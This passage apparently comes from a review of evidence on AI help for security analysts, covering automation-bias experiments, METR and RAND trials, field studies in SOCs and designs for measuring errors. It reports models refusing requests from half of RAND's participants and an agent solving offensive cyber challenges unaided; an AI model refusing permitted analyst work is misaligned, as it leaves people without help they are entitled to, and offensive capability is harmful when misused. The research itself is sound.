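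The best-known recent experiment on the subject, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), used a task unrelated to security. The researchers showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. They had written the figures themselves to control the mistakes. Half of the workers, chosen at random, also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one.

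The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Both findings are accurate, but the extra effort did not make people less accurate overall. Those who had to enter a figure were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the others, because the extra work also stopped them from rejecting correct figures. Accuracy was about the same once Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors.

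That trade-off suits emissions tables better than intrusions, where missing a wrong answer usually does more harm than rechecking a right one. Rejecting a model's script also takes far more work than typing a number, because the analyst then has to repair the script or write another. A SOC could make objecting easier by letting analysts mark a result as doubtful and pass it on without having to fix it themselves.

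Whether workers caught a mistake depended more on its type than on anything the researchers deliberately varied. Workers caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for valid figures, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen. Time-zone and log-rotation errors are of this last type. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no difference, and neither did showing people three wrong suggestions at the start.

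These were crowd workers with a few minutes' training, and analysts who know their logs should do better. Bengio and colleagues mention a precaution that would suit a SOC, the reliance drill, in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff notice when the AI is wrong. Bono's planted verdicts are essentially a reliance drill, and a team could run its own with scripts from closed cases.

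### No trial of writing investigation code

A limited search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no trial that randomly assigned people to write investigation code with or without an AI model, although products already offer AI help with this task. *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis* (Yusifbayli, 2025), a master's thesis, lists a Security Copilot function that turns a plain-language question into KQL, the query language for searching Microsoft's security logs. None of the four tasks in Microsoft's trials tested this function.

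In the thesis's own test, analysts investigated incidents once by hand and once with Security Copilot, and they took much less time with Copilot. Some of the saving may have come from practice if the manual round was first.

Two other studies come close. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours as they worked out what unfamiliar programs did, and found that AI models both helped and harmed the work. The task was again to read code, not write it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a trial in which people write code. It uses a crossover design, where each person works both with and without AI, and aims to include 60 freelance developers who repair security weaknesses under time pressure. The researchers deliberately chose general developers over security experts, and the repairs go into programs that others will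 keep using, so even this trial would not test the ten-line scripts that analysts write.

A trial of investigation code could borrow the best ideas from the phishing study. Analysts would work on past cases with their normal tools, and a random half would also have a model that writes queries and scripts. In one case per person, the researchers would replace the model's first script with one containing a known silent error, such as a search that stops at midnight UTC. They would run every final script on hidden logs and time each analyst until they commit to an answer. If seeing a model's script raised the share of analysts who miss the error from 17% to 46%, as the agent's verdicts did for emails, about 40 analysts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Microsoft's trials had nearly twice that many.

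## Randomised trials of people programming or hacking with AI

Participants do write code in trials with software developers and with people solving hacking challenges, so these trials can partly fill the gap left by the trials with analysts. The two most relevant come from METR and from RAND, a US research organisation. Newer AI tools have made the results of both out of date, but the trials' designs and the problems the researchers ran into are still useful.

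### Developers who slowed down without noticing

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had done so for five years on average. They listed real jobs they wanted to do for their project, such as fixing a bug. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job, with equal probability. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

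The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the slowdown may have been quite small. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers adjusted for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. They were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The novices in the Security Copilot trial had also reported saving far more time than they actually saved.

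The comparison of times is fairer than most because people couldn't easily gain speed by submitting poor work. Another developer usually reviewed the code, and the time spent on corrections counted. *On METR's AI Coding RCT*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, includes the objection that METR paid developers by the hour ($150), so they had little reason to hurry while the AI worked. Screen recordings give this some support, since developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time when they could use AI.

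Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including excessive optimism about AI. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge the developers had built up over years. It was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

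### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new developers' time by 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

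METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

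Withholding even a few tasks from a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take an hour with or without AI, and two that each take five hours by hand but one hour with AI. AI would reduce the total from 18 hours to 10, a saving of 44%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial of the other eight will show no saving.

The recorded times were unreliable too. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and had trouble saying how long each task took. Some were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the condition without AI, and one finished none of them.

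METR has since said that newer models speed developers up materially, and that the true effect is probably larger than the raw data suggest. That seems likely, but the argument about missing tasks relies on developers knowing where AI would help them most, and the first trial showed that they can misjudge it badly. The second trial alone can't establish how large the speed-up is.

### Later studies with coding agents

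One way round the problem is to give everybody AI. METR's note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everybody had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

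The pilot avoids both kinds of selection because nobody had to give up AI and nobody could choose the task. Counting active time also suits people who do something else while an agent runs, although a SOC would need to record elapsed time as well. But the pilot covers only one task and doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, studied whether people understand code that an agent wrote for them. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a small web game. A randomly chosen group had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, instead of no AI, because participants told not to use AI often use it anyway. The researchers scored the games against 15 rules that the students couldn't see.

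The students with the agent finished faster and their games followed more of the rules, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. With the agent, weaker programmers submitted code as accurate as stronger programmers' code but understood less of it. A SOC manager who saw only the finished scripts would therefore have trouble telling which analysts could check them.

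All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their game without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started with better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the agent affected how accurate the first version was. The study also used GPT-4.1, an old model, though a better model wouldn't necessarily leave people with a better understanding of its code.

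Researchers can also try to estimate time savings without a comparison group. For METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long each task would have taken by hand. The estimated speed-ups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI, a research group, points out in a similar analysis that such figures overstate the gain, because people wouldn't have written some of the code at all without AI. Similarly, an analyst who asks a model for twenty queries they wouldn't otherwise have written hasn't saved the hours that writing them by hand would have taken. The extra queries may well improve the investigation, but researchers have to measure that improvement by the findings they produce.

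### Maintained projects and single-use scripts

METR's developers were adding to code that other people would use and maintain for years, whereas an analyst may be finished with a script within the hour. Some of the differences between the two kinds of work make AI more useful to the analyst, and others make it riskier.

| | METR's developers | An analyst with a new log | For the analyst, this makes AI |
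|---|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Over a million lines | Usually none | More useful |
| Familiarity | Five years with the project | Perhaps none with the data | More useful, but harder to check |
| Required finish | Tests, documentation and house style | A correct answer | More useful |
| Unwritten knowledge | How the project does things | How this company keeps its logs | No more useful |
| Review | Usually another developer | Usually nobody | Riskier |
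| Length of the job | About two hours | Often under half an hour | Less useful if it is slow to start |

How polished the code must be probably matters a great deal. In preliminary tests by Becker and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone often got the core of a task right on some projects, but left out documentation and tests or broke the style rules. A script that an analyst runs once wouldn't need to meet those requirements.

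Small, separate tasks also produced one of the largest speed-ups on record. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which programmers wrote a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot took 56% less time than those without it. But the programmers could see the automatic tests their code had to pass, which showed them when they had succeeded, much like the flag in a hacking competition. The model had also probably seen many similar servers in training. An investigator working with a log from an unfamiliar system has neither advantage.

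Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision, so less of the gain reached the firms' output. The firms weren't randomly assigned, but it is plausible that review limited the gain in this way. In an investigation, nobody reviews the script, so most of this delay would disappear, but the mistakes a reviewer would have caught would end up in the conclusions.

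Familiarity with the material is the hardest difference to judge. METR's first trial suggests that AI helps most where people know least, so it could help an analyst facing an unfamiliar log. However, METR's developers could reject more than half of the AI's suggestions because they knew what correct code looked like. An analyst who has never seen the log may have no grounds for rejecting a script that skips half the evidence. The cases where AI saves the most time may therefore also have the most unnoticed errors.

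### RAND's trial of novices and technical users

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled people carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no access to AI. The researchers divided the participants into skill tiers, from novices to people with technical skills, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Participants had up to eight hours for three series of challenges, each representing an attack from beginning to end.

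Almost nobody completed the two harder series, with or without AI. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest series by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Most of the estimated effects on completion were not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference. If 20% of novices finished without AI and 38% with it, a trial would need about 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RAND had 157 people across both groups and all tiers. Even a much larger trial would have found little on the harder challenges, because it is hard to compare groups on tasks that nearly everyone fails.

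Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither result was statistically significant. These figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish, but slowly, their times would lower the AI group's average speed.

The timing of the help is more relevant to a SOC. Novices benefited most on the first questions of each series, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. AI might likewise help an L1 analyst who has never written a query to start an investigation, but the analyst might still be unable to finish it.

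Models also refused requests from half of the people with AI, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. Analysts who ask a model to decode an attacker's script may also get refusals, so a trial in a SOC should record refusals separately from wrong answers.

### Overtaken before publication

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published a second report, in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck. RAND concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now complete challenges that had defeated technical people who had AI help and eight hours to work.

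This second test had no random assignment and no novices. It shows what the agent could do, but the conclusion about novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one given how little the agent needs from its user. The models were also newer and could now run commands themselves instead of advising a person in a chat window. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

The trial used some of the best models available in August 2025 and doesn't seem to have been careless. Recruiting 157 people, testing them for up to eight hours, analysing the data and reviewing the report took until May 2026. If the length of task that models can handle doubles about every five months, it nearly quadruples in that time. The second report describes AI as of April 2026, so the trial's practical message was out of date a month before RAND published it. The second report has also aged, since AISI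 describes a rapid advance in cyber capability after April.

Sixteen researchers with experience of such trials describe related problems in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Models can change during a study, and people in the control group may start using AI elsewhere. One proposed remedy is to keep the model version fixed, which makes clear what the trial tested but means the model will be old by the time the results appear.

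Some parts of a trial stay useful longer than others. The results of people working without AI remain a useful human baseline as long as the tasks stay secret and the job stays much the same. Researchers can also put questions from an earlier trial to new models to check whether the advice has improved, as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) did in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* with transcripts from a 2025 biology trial.

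A better model should make fewer mistakes, but uncaught errors in a SOC may not fall as fast, because people may stop looking for mistakes as they become rarer. Suppose a new model reduces the share of wrong scripts from 20% to 8%, while the chance that the analyst catches a mistake drops from 50% to 30%. Uncaught errors then fall from 10% of scripts to 5.6%, a 44% drop compared with a 60% drop in mistakes. Rerunning the model alone wouldn't show that analysts now catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

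### Combining the designs for investigation code

A trial of investigation code could assign AI task by task, as METR did, and recruit several skill tiers, as RAND did. For example, 30 analysts could each investigate six past cases. For each analyst, a computer would randomly choose which three cases to do with AI and the order of all six. The researchers would choose the cases, so analysts couldn't withhold any. This would lose little realism, because analysts on shift normally take whatever alerts arrive.

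Each analyst then serves as their own comparison, which removes most of the noise from differences in skill. Let *a* be the variance between analysts in their average times, *w* the variance between cases for the same analyst, and *m* the number of cases each analyst does. A trial that gives each analyst only one condition needs more people by a factor of:

1 + m × a / w

If *a* and *w* are equal and each analyst does six cases, the factor is seven. Thirty analysts would then give as precise an estimate as 210 in the other design. The real advantage will be smaller, because the formula assumes that AI helps everybody equally.

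The main drawback is that analysts can carry knowledge from one case to the next. An analyst who learns from the model's script that a server logs in UTC will remember it when working without AI, so each case needs a different log system. A case with a planted error in the model's script should come last, since analysts who spot the error will trust the model less afterwards. The researchers should also report how many analysts declined to work without AI, and count unfinished cases under their randomly assigned condition.

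Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, would prevent researchers from choosing a favourable measure afterwards. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) found 187 measures in research on AI coding assistants and productivity, while a typical study uses about five. For investigation code, the main measure could be the share of cases in which the final script gives the right answer on hidden logs within the time limit. Time is a poor main measure here because no reviewer ensures that fast and slow scripts are equally good.

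The plan should also define the skill tiers and state which differences between them the study will test. With two tiers of equal size, detecting a difference in AI's effect between them takes about four times as many analysts as detecting an average effect of the same size. A study of thirty analysts might show that AI helps on average, but probably not that it helps L1 analysts more than L2 analysts.

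When a much better model comes out, a second round could compare the old model with the new one, as METR's pilot did, without asking anybody to work unaided. If the first model cut working time by 30% and the new one cuts the remaining time by 20%, analysts using the new model need 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the time they would need unaided. This assumes that the analysts and cases in both rounds are similar.

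*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong proposal, estimates that testing people with each new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000, and perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity. A second round of testing also needs the old model, which its supplier may have withdrawn by then, so the first round should include at least one open-weight model, whose files the researchers can download and keep.

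## Evidence from security teams at work

Analysts were already using AI models on real cases while researchers were designing trials. Logs, fieldwork, company data and interviews from working security operations centers show what analysts used the models for and which results they accepted, but provide much less evidence about whether the models' code was correct.

### What analysts asked for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, and used the model voluntarily. More than half were first-line analysts, but all except three interns had three to five years' experience, which would make them L2 in the scheme that Casoria and colleagues use.

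Commands were the most common subject, at 31% of queries, followed by writing and editing text at 22%. Code, scripts and search patterns made up another 11%. But most of the technical questions were requests for the model to explain something rather than write it.

| Request | Queries | Share of all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Explain or analyse a command | 861 | 28% |
| "Code writing and understanding" | 128 | 4% |
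| Write a search query | 72 | 2% |
| Explain a script | 44 | 1% |
| Write a command | 17 | Under 1% |

The last two kinds of writing, queries and commands, make up less than 3% of the total. Even if everything under "code writing and understanding" were a request for new code, the share would be only 7%, though some less common labels might add a little.

The setup probably discouraged requests for code. GPT-4 had no access to the company's systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data. An analyst who wanted a working log query would have had to describe the log format first, whereas an analyst asking about a command only had to paste it in. Current agents can read the logs and run their own queries, so analysts today very likely ask for more code than analysts did in this setup.

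Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether a file was malicious. CSIRO (2025), the Australian national science agency that analysed the data, takes this as a sign that analysts prefer evidence and context to a direct answer. That may be true, but GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour without being asked, so an analyst who typed "what does this do" could receive a verdict anyway. The logs don't show how much analysts relied on such verdicts.

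Use of the model grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the first summer to more than 30 in early 2024. One analyst sent about 600 of the queries, but excluding that analyst didn't change the order of the most common tasks. This growth suggests that people found the model helpful, but Singh and colleagues had no data on speed or accuracy, and they note that some of the interest may have come from novelty.

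Thirteen analysts stopped using the model within two months. One stopped after two wrong answers in a row, and another after the model refused a request. Analysts can only be put off by mistakes they notice, so a model whose errors mostly go unnoticed could remain popular for a long time.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of South Florida team's fieldwork in the SOC of a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as entry-level analysts and built an AI agent, the Companion, around the SOC's existing routine. Given a ticket (the record of an alert), the Companion searches the logs, checks outside addresses against threat databases, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a closing report. It ran on small models inside the SOC, so the results don't show what the strongest models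 could do.

Six experienced analysts used the Companion during the last four months of the fieldwork. The researchers studied the 108 tickets the analysts had put through it by the end of July 2026. In 98 of them (91%), the analyst reused at least part of the draft in the closing report. The analysts kept the draft's verdict in 67% of tickets and its recommended action in 69%.

Local knowledge explained many of the disagreements. The Companion labeled 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 came from one detection rule for a kind of Cloudflare tunnel that can make a computer reachable from outside the network. Such a tunnel would be alarming in many companies but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices.

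The analysts were probably right about most of the tunnels. However, an attacker can set up a tunnel as easily as a student can, and no independent reviewer reinvestigated the tickets. The published counts also imply that analysts agreed with all 38 of the Companion's "benign" verdicts. Either the Companion never cleared a real attack or the analysts missed every one it cleared. In the phishing trial, analysts overlooked far more attacks when an agent had marked them safe, which is a reason not to assume that the Companion never cleared a real attack.

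In one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that it had made up. The address appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, and the analyst discovered the error by asking where the address came from. Banstola and colleagues see this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. It shows that one analyst was vigilant on one occasion, but we can't tell how many errors analysts missed by counting the ones they caught.

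The study also provides little evidence about freely written code, because the Companion could only call functions the researchers had set up in advance. It chose the function and supplied details such as an address, but could not write its own parser or script. The functions could only read data, so a failed run wasted time but damaged nothing. This restriction may be worth copying, because a SOC that turns its most common searches into tested functions can have people settle the time zone and the choice of log file once, instead of relying on a model to get them right in every new script.

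### Where the 30–50% saving comes from

Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved its three heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket. They measured how long tickets took with the Companion. The ticketing system didn't record when an analyst started working on a ticket by hand, so they used the manual times that analysts had reported before the rollout.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the Companion | Estimated time by hand | Saving the analyst reported afterwards |
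|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes | About half |
| A3 | 39 | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, up to an hour for a new kind of case | About 40% |
| A5 | 19 | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes if routine, 20–30 if complex | 10 minutes a ticket |

The Companion saved A2 about half the time or almost none, depending on which end of A2's estimate is more accurate. A5's time was more than twice their estimate for a routine ticket but close to their estimate for a complex one. We don't know which tickets were routine, so we can't tell whether A5 got faster or slower.

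The measured times are probably too long, because they include time when an analyst was dealing with another alert or had gone home. This would make the saving look smaller than it was. But people in the Microsoft and METR trials overestimated how much time AI had saved them, and these analysts may have done the same.

They also chose which tickets to give to the Companion, which can make the AI appear to save time when it doesn't. Suppose easy tickets take 10 minutes each and hard ones take 40, with or without the AI. If analysts use it only for the easy tickets, it will seem to cut the average time per ticket by 75%.

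### What long use reveals

Fieldwork can still reveal things that a short trial would miss. The analysts used the Companion for only three tickets in its first four weeks. They normally attached screenshots from other security tools to their reports, but the Companion gave them the same information as text, and they didn't want to use text instead. After the researchers made it capture screenshots, use rose, and in the final weeks it handled about half of the SOC's tickets. If the researchers had run only a two-hour laboratory test in April, they would probably have concluded that analysts had no interest in the tool.

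Screenshots mattered to the analysts because they were responsible for the closing report, and a screenshot let them check a claim without repeating the search. This reduced the checking time in the formula for time to a checked answer. But a screenshot only proves that a search returned a certain result. In the New York case, a screenshot of an empty result would have been genuine even though the script had opened the wrong day's log.

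Over time, analysts also rewrote the tool's standing instructions to suit their own habits. The median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98% with instructions they had written themselves, compared with 70% with the original ones. This shows that they liked the drafts better, but not that the drafts were more accurate. Some of the difference may also come from which analysts wrote their own instructions.

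A second field study involved work closer to investigation code. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months that two doctoral students spent with the security team of a multinational company. The students worked with 18 practitioners to build several AI tools, including one that writes queries. At first they gave the tools example queries from the security vendor. After testing early versions, they added examples from their own fieldwork, and later the analysts contributed real queries. Hahn and colleagues report that scepticism gave way to regular use. The vendor's examples alone seem not to have been enough, which fits the evidence that familiarity with a particular system matters more than general skill.

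### Microsoft's data from live operations

Companies that sell security tools can observe far more teams than a fieldworker can. In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, Bono, Grana and their Microsoft colleagues (2025) examined how adoption of generative AI was associated with four measures of security and IT work.

| Measure | Difference associated with adopting AI |
|---|---|
| Alerts per incident | 22.9% fewer |
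| Chance that a closed incident is reopened | 68.4% lower |
| Time to classify an alert about leaked data | 18.4% shorter |
| Time to resolve conflicting device policies | 54.3% shorter |

The study compares work with and without the tool, but organisations chose whether to adopt it. A company that buys an AI assistant may also be hiring analysts, replacing old software or tuning its detection rules, and any of these could improve the same measures. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot conclude that AI caused the differences because of confounders they could not observe.

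Microsoft is less careful in its marketing, where it says that Security Copilot "reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23%". It also advertises a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident. That figure is also an association from live operations, with the same problem of unobserved confounders.

Resolution time is especially easy to misread if the clock starts when the alert fires. Suppose an alert waits an hour for an analyst, who then investigates it for 30 minutes. If the company hires enough people to halve the wait, resolution time falls by a third, from 90 minutes to 60, even though the investigation still takes 30 minutes. If the company bought an AI assistant in the same month, the assistant could easily get credit for the improvement.

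The result for reopened incidents would be the most useful for judging accuracy, but it depends heavily on how the researchers prepared the data. Without their filtering, the reduction shrinks from 68.4% to 18.9% and could be due to chance (p = 0.137). Reopening is also a poor measure of whether the conclusion was right, because a team reopens a case only when somebody suspects a mistake. If AI made analysts more likely to accept a wrong answer, fewer cases would be reopened and the measure would improve.

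None of the four measures covers the queries and scripts that analysts ran. Better summaries, for example, could improve any of them without any change in the code's reliability.

### What practitioners say about missed attacks

Interviews can cover many SOCs and problems that company data don't record. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (August 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Seven were analysts, and the others were engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. Each interview lasted about 80 minutes. Participants listed possible uses of AI, rated how useful and feasible each would be, and drew a workflow that included AI. They then had to argue against their own design.

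Many participants valued AI for turning plain-language questions into log queries. One security chief liked the query tool built into their company's monitoring product because "I don't need any technical knowledge". But someone who can't write a query will struggle to notice when the AI's query searches the wrong hours. Other participants found that general-purpose models often wrote incorrect queries. An engineer who had tried them for detection rules said they mixed up details of different products.

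Participants also gave an example of missing local knowledge. One manager's AI kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. These false alarms were a visible nuisance, but it would be much harder to discover the reverse mistake, in which an AI dismisses a real theft because it resembles a backup.

The paper's title refers to a shift from "chasing ghosts" to "missed attacks", which practitioners linked to over-reliance as they delegate more work to AI. The researchers introduced over-reliance as one of five risks for participants to assess, which may have made it more prominent, though participants also raised concerns before then. All participants had already used these models, and most were in Western Europe.

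The interviews are good evidence that experienced people expect this problem, and the phishing trial supports that expectation. The interviews can't show how often the problem happens, because practitioners can describe a missed attack only if somebody eventually found it. Logs, tickets and reopened cases have the same limit. A laboratory study with planted evidence can count what analysts miss, but it can't easily reproduce a campus full of student tunnels or a particular company's backup schedule.

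### Records for a before-and-after comparison

A SOC that plans to introduce AI-written code could avoid many of these problems by keeping better records, if it starts before the rollout. By the end of the South Florida study, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." By then it is too late to measure how long that analyst takes to work a ticket by hand. Records from two or three months of ordinary work would make a reasonable baseline.

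| Record | What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Script history | Every version of a query or script that somebody ran, whether a person or a model wrote it, and which files and hours it searched | Finding errors in the model's draft and seeing who repaired them |
| Time stamps | When the alert fired, and when the analyst opened the case, ran each script, paused and settled on an answer | Separating work from waiting |
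| Later corrections | Each changed conclusion, with the date and how the team discovered the mistake | Counting errors that somebody noticed |
| Evidence | A copy of the relevant logs as they were when the case closed | Running the code again and reinvestigating the case |

Casoria and colleagues list standard measures that separate the stages, including the time from an alert to the start of triage and the time spent on analysis. Of these two, only the analysis time is likely to show whether AI makes an investigation faster.

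A comparison of corrections before and after the rollout needs the same follow-up period for every case. By July, people have had six months to notice a mistake in a case closed in January, but only one month for a case closed in June, so the newer cases can look more accurate than they are. Counting only corrections made within, say, 60 days of closure removes this advantage.

The comparison should also include every eligible case, whether or not the analyst used AI for it, so that using AI mainly on easy cases doesn't make it seem to save more time than it does. Some teams should get the tool later than others. If the first team's average time per case falls from 40 minutes to 28 after the rollout, and a team still waiting for the tool falls from 40 to 34 over the same months, then about 6 of the 12 minutes saved are probably not due to AI. Choosing at random which team goes first would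 make the rollout a small randomised trial, although the result would remain uncertain with only a few teams.

None of this reveals errors that nobody noticed. To find them, the SOC needs to reinvestigate a sample of closed cases, much as Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to redo some tickets. The reinvestigators should get the saved logs and plenty of time, but not the original verdict, the original code or any sign of whether AI was involved. They shouldn't use the same AI model either, because it might repeat its mistake. Once they have committed to an answer, they can compare their work with the original script to find where the two diverged.

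It makes sense to oversample the cases in which a script found nothing, since missed evidence is most likely to hide there. The estimate then has to correct for this. Suppose a SOC closed 1,000 cases, 200 of them after an empty result, and reinvestigates 100 from each group. It finds 8 wrong conclusions among the empty results and 2 among the others. The estimated number of wrong conclusions is:

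200 × 8% + 800 × 2% = 16 + 16 = 32, or 3.2% of all cases

Simply dividing the 10 errors by the 200 reinvestigated cases would have given 5%.

Reinvestigation takes a lot of skilled work when errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong conclusions from 10% to 5%, a SOC would need a simple random sample of about 435 cases from before the rollout and another 435 from after it. At an hour each, that is 870 hours. With 100 cases from each period, it could reliably detect only a large change, such as a rise from 10% to 25%. The smaller sample might still be worthwhile, because a SOC would want to know if its analysts had started to reach wrong conclusions that often.

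Even a perfect reinvestigation would miss attacks that never raised an alert, because nobody opened a case for them. The SOC could add some cases with known answers by staging harmless attacks on its own network, as in the SAIBERSOC method for testing SOCs, and mixing them into normal work before and after the rollout. Analysts should know that such tests take place, but not when.
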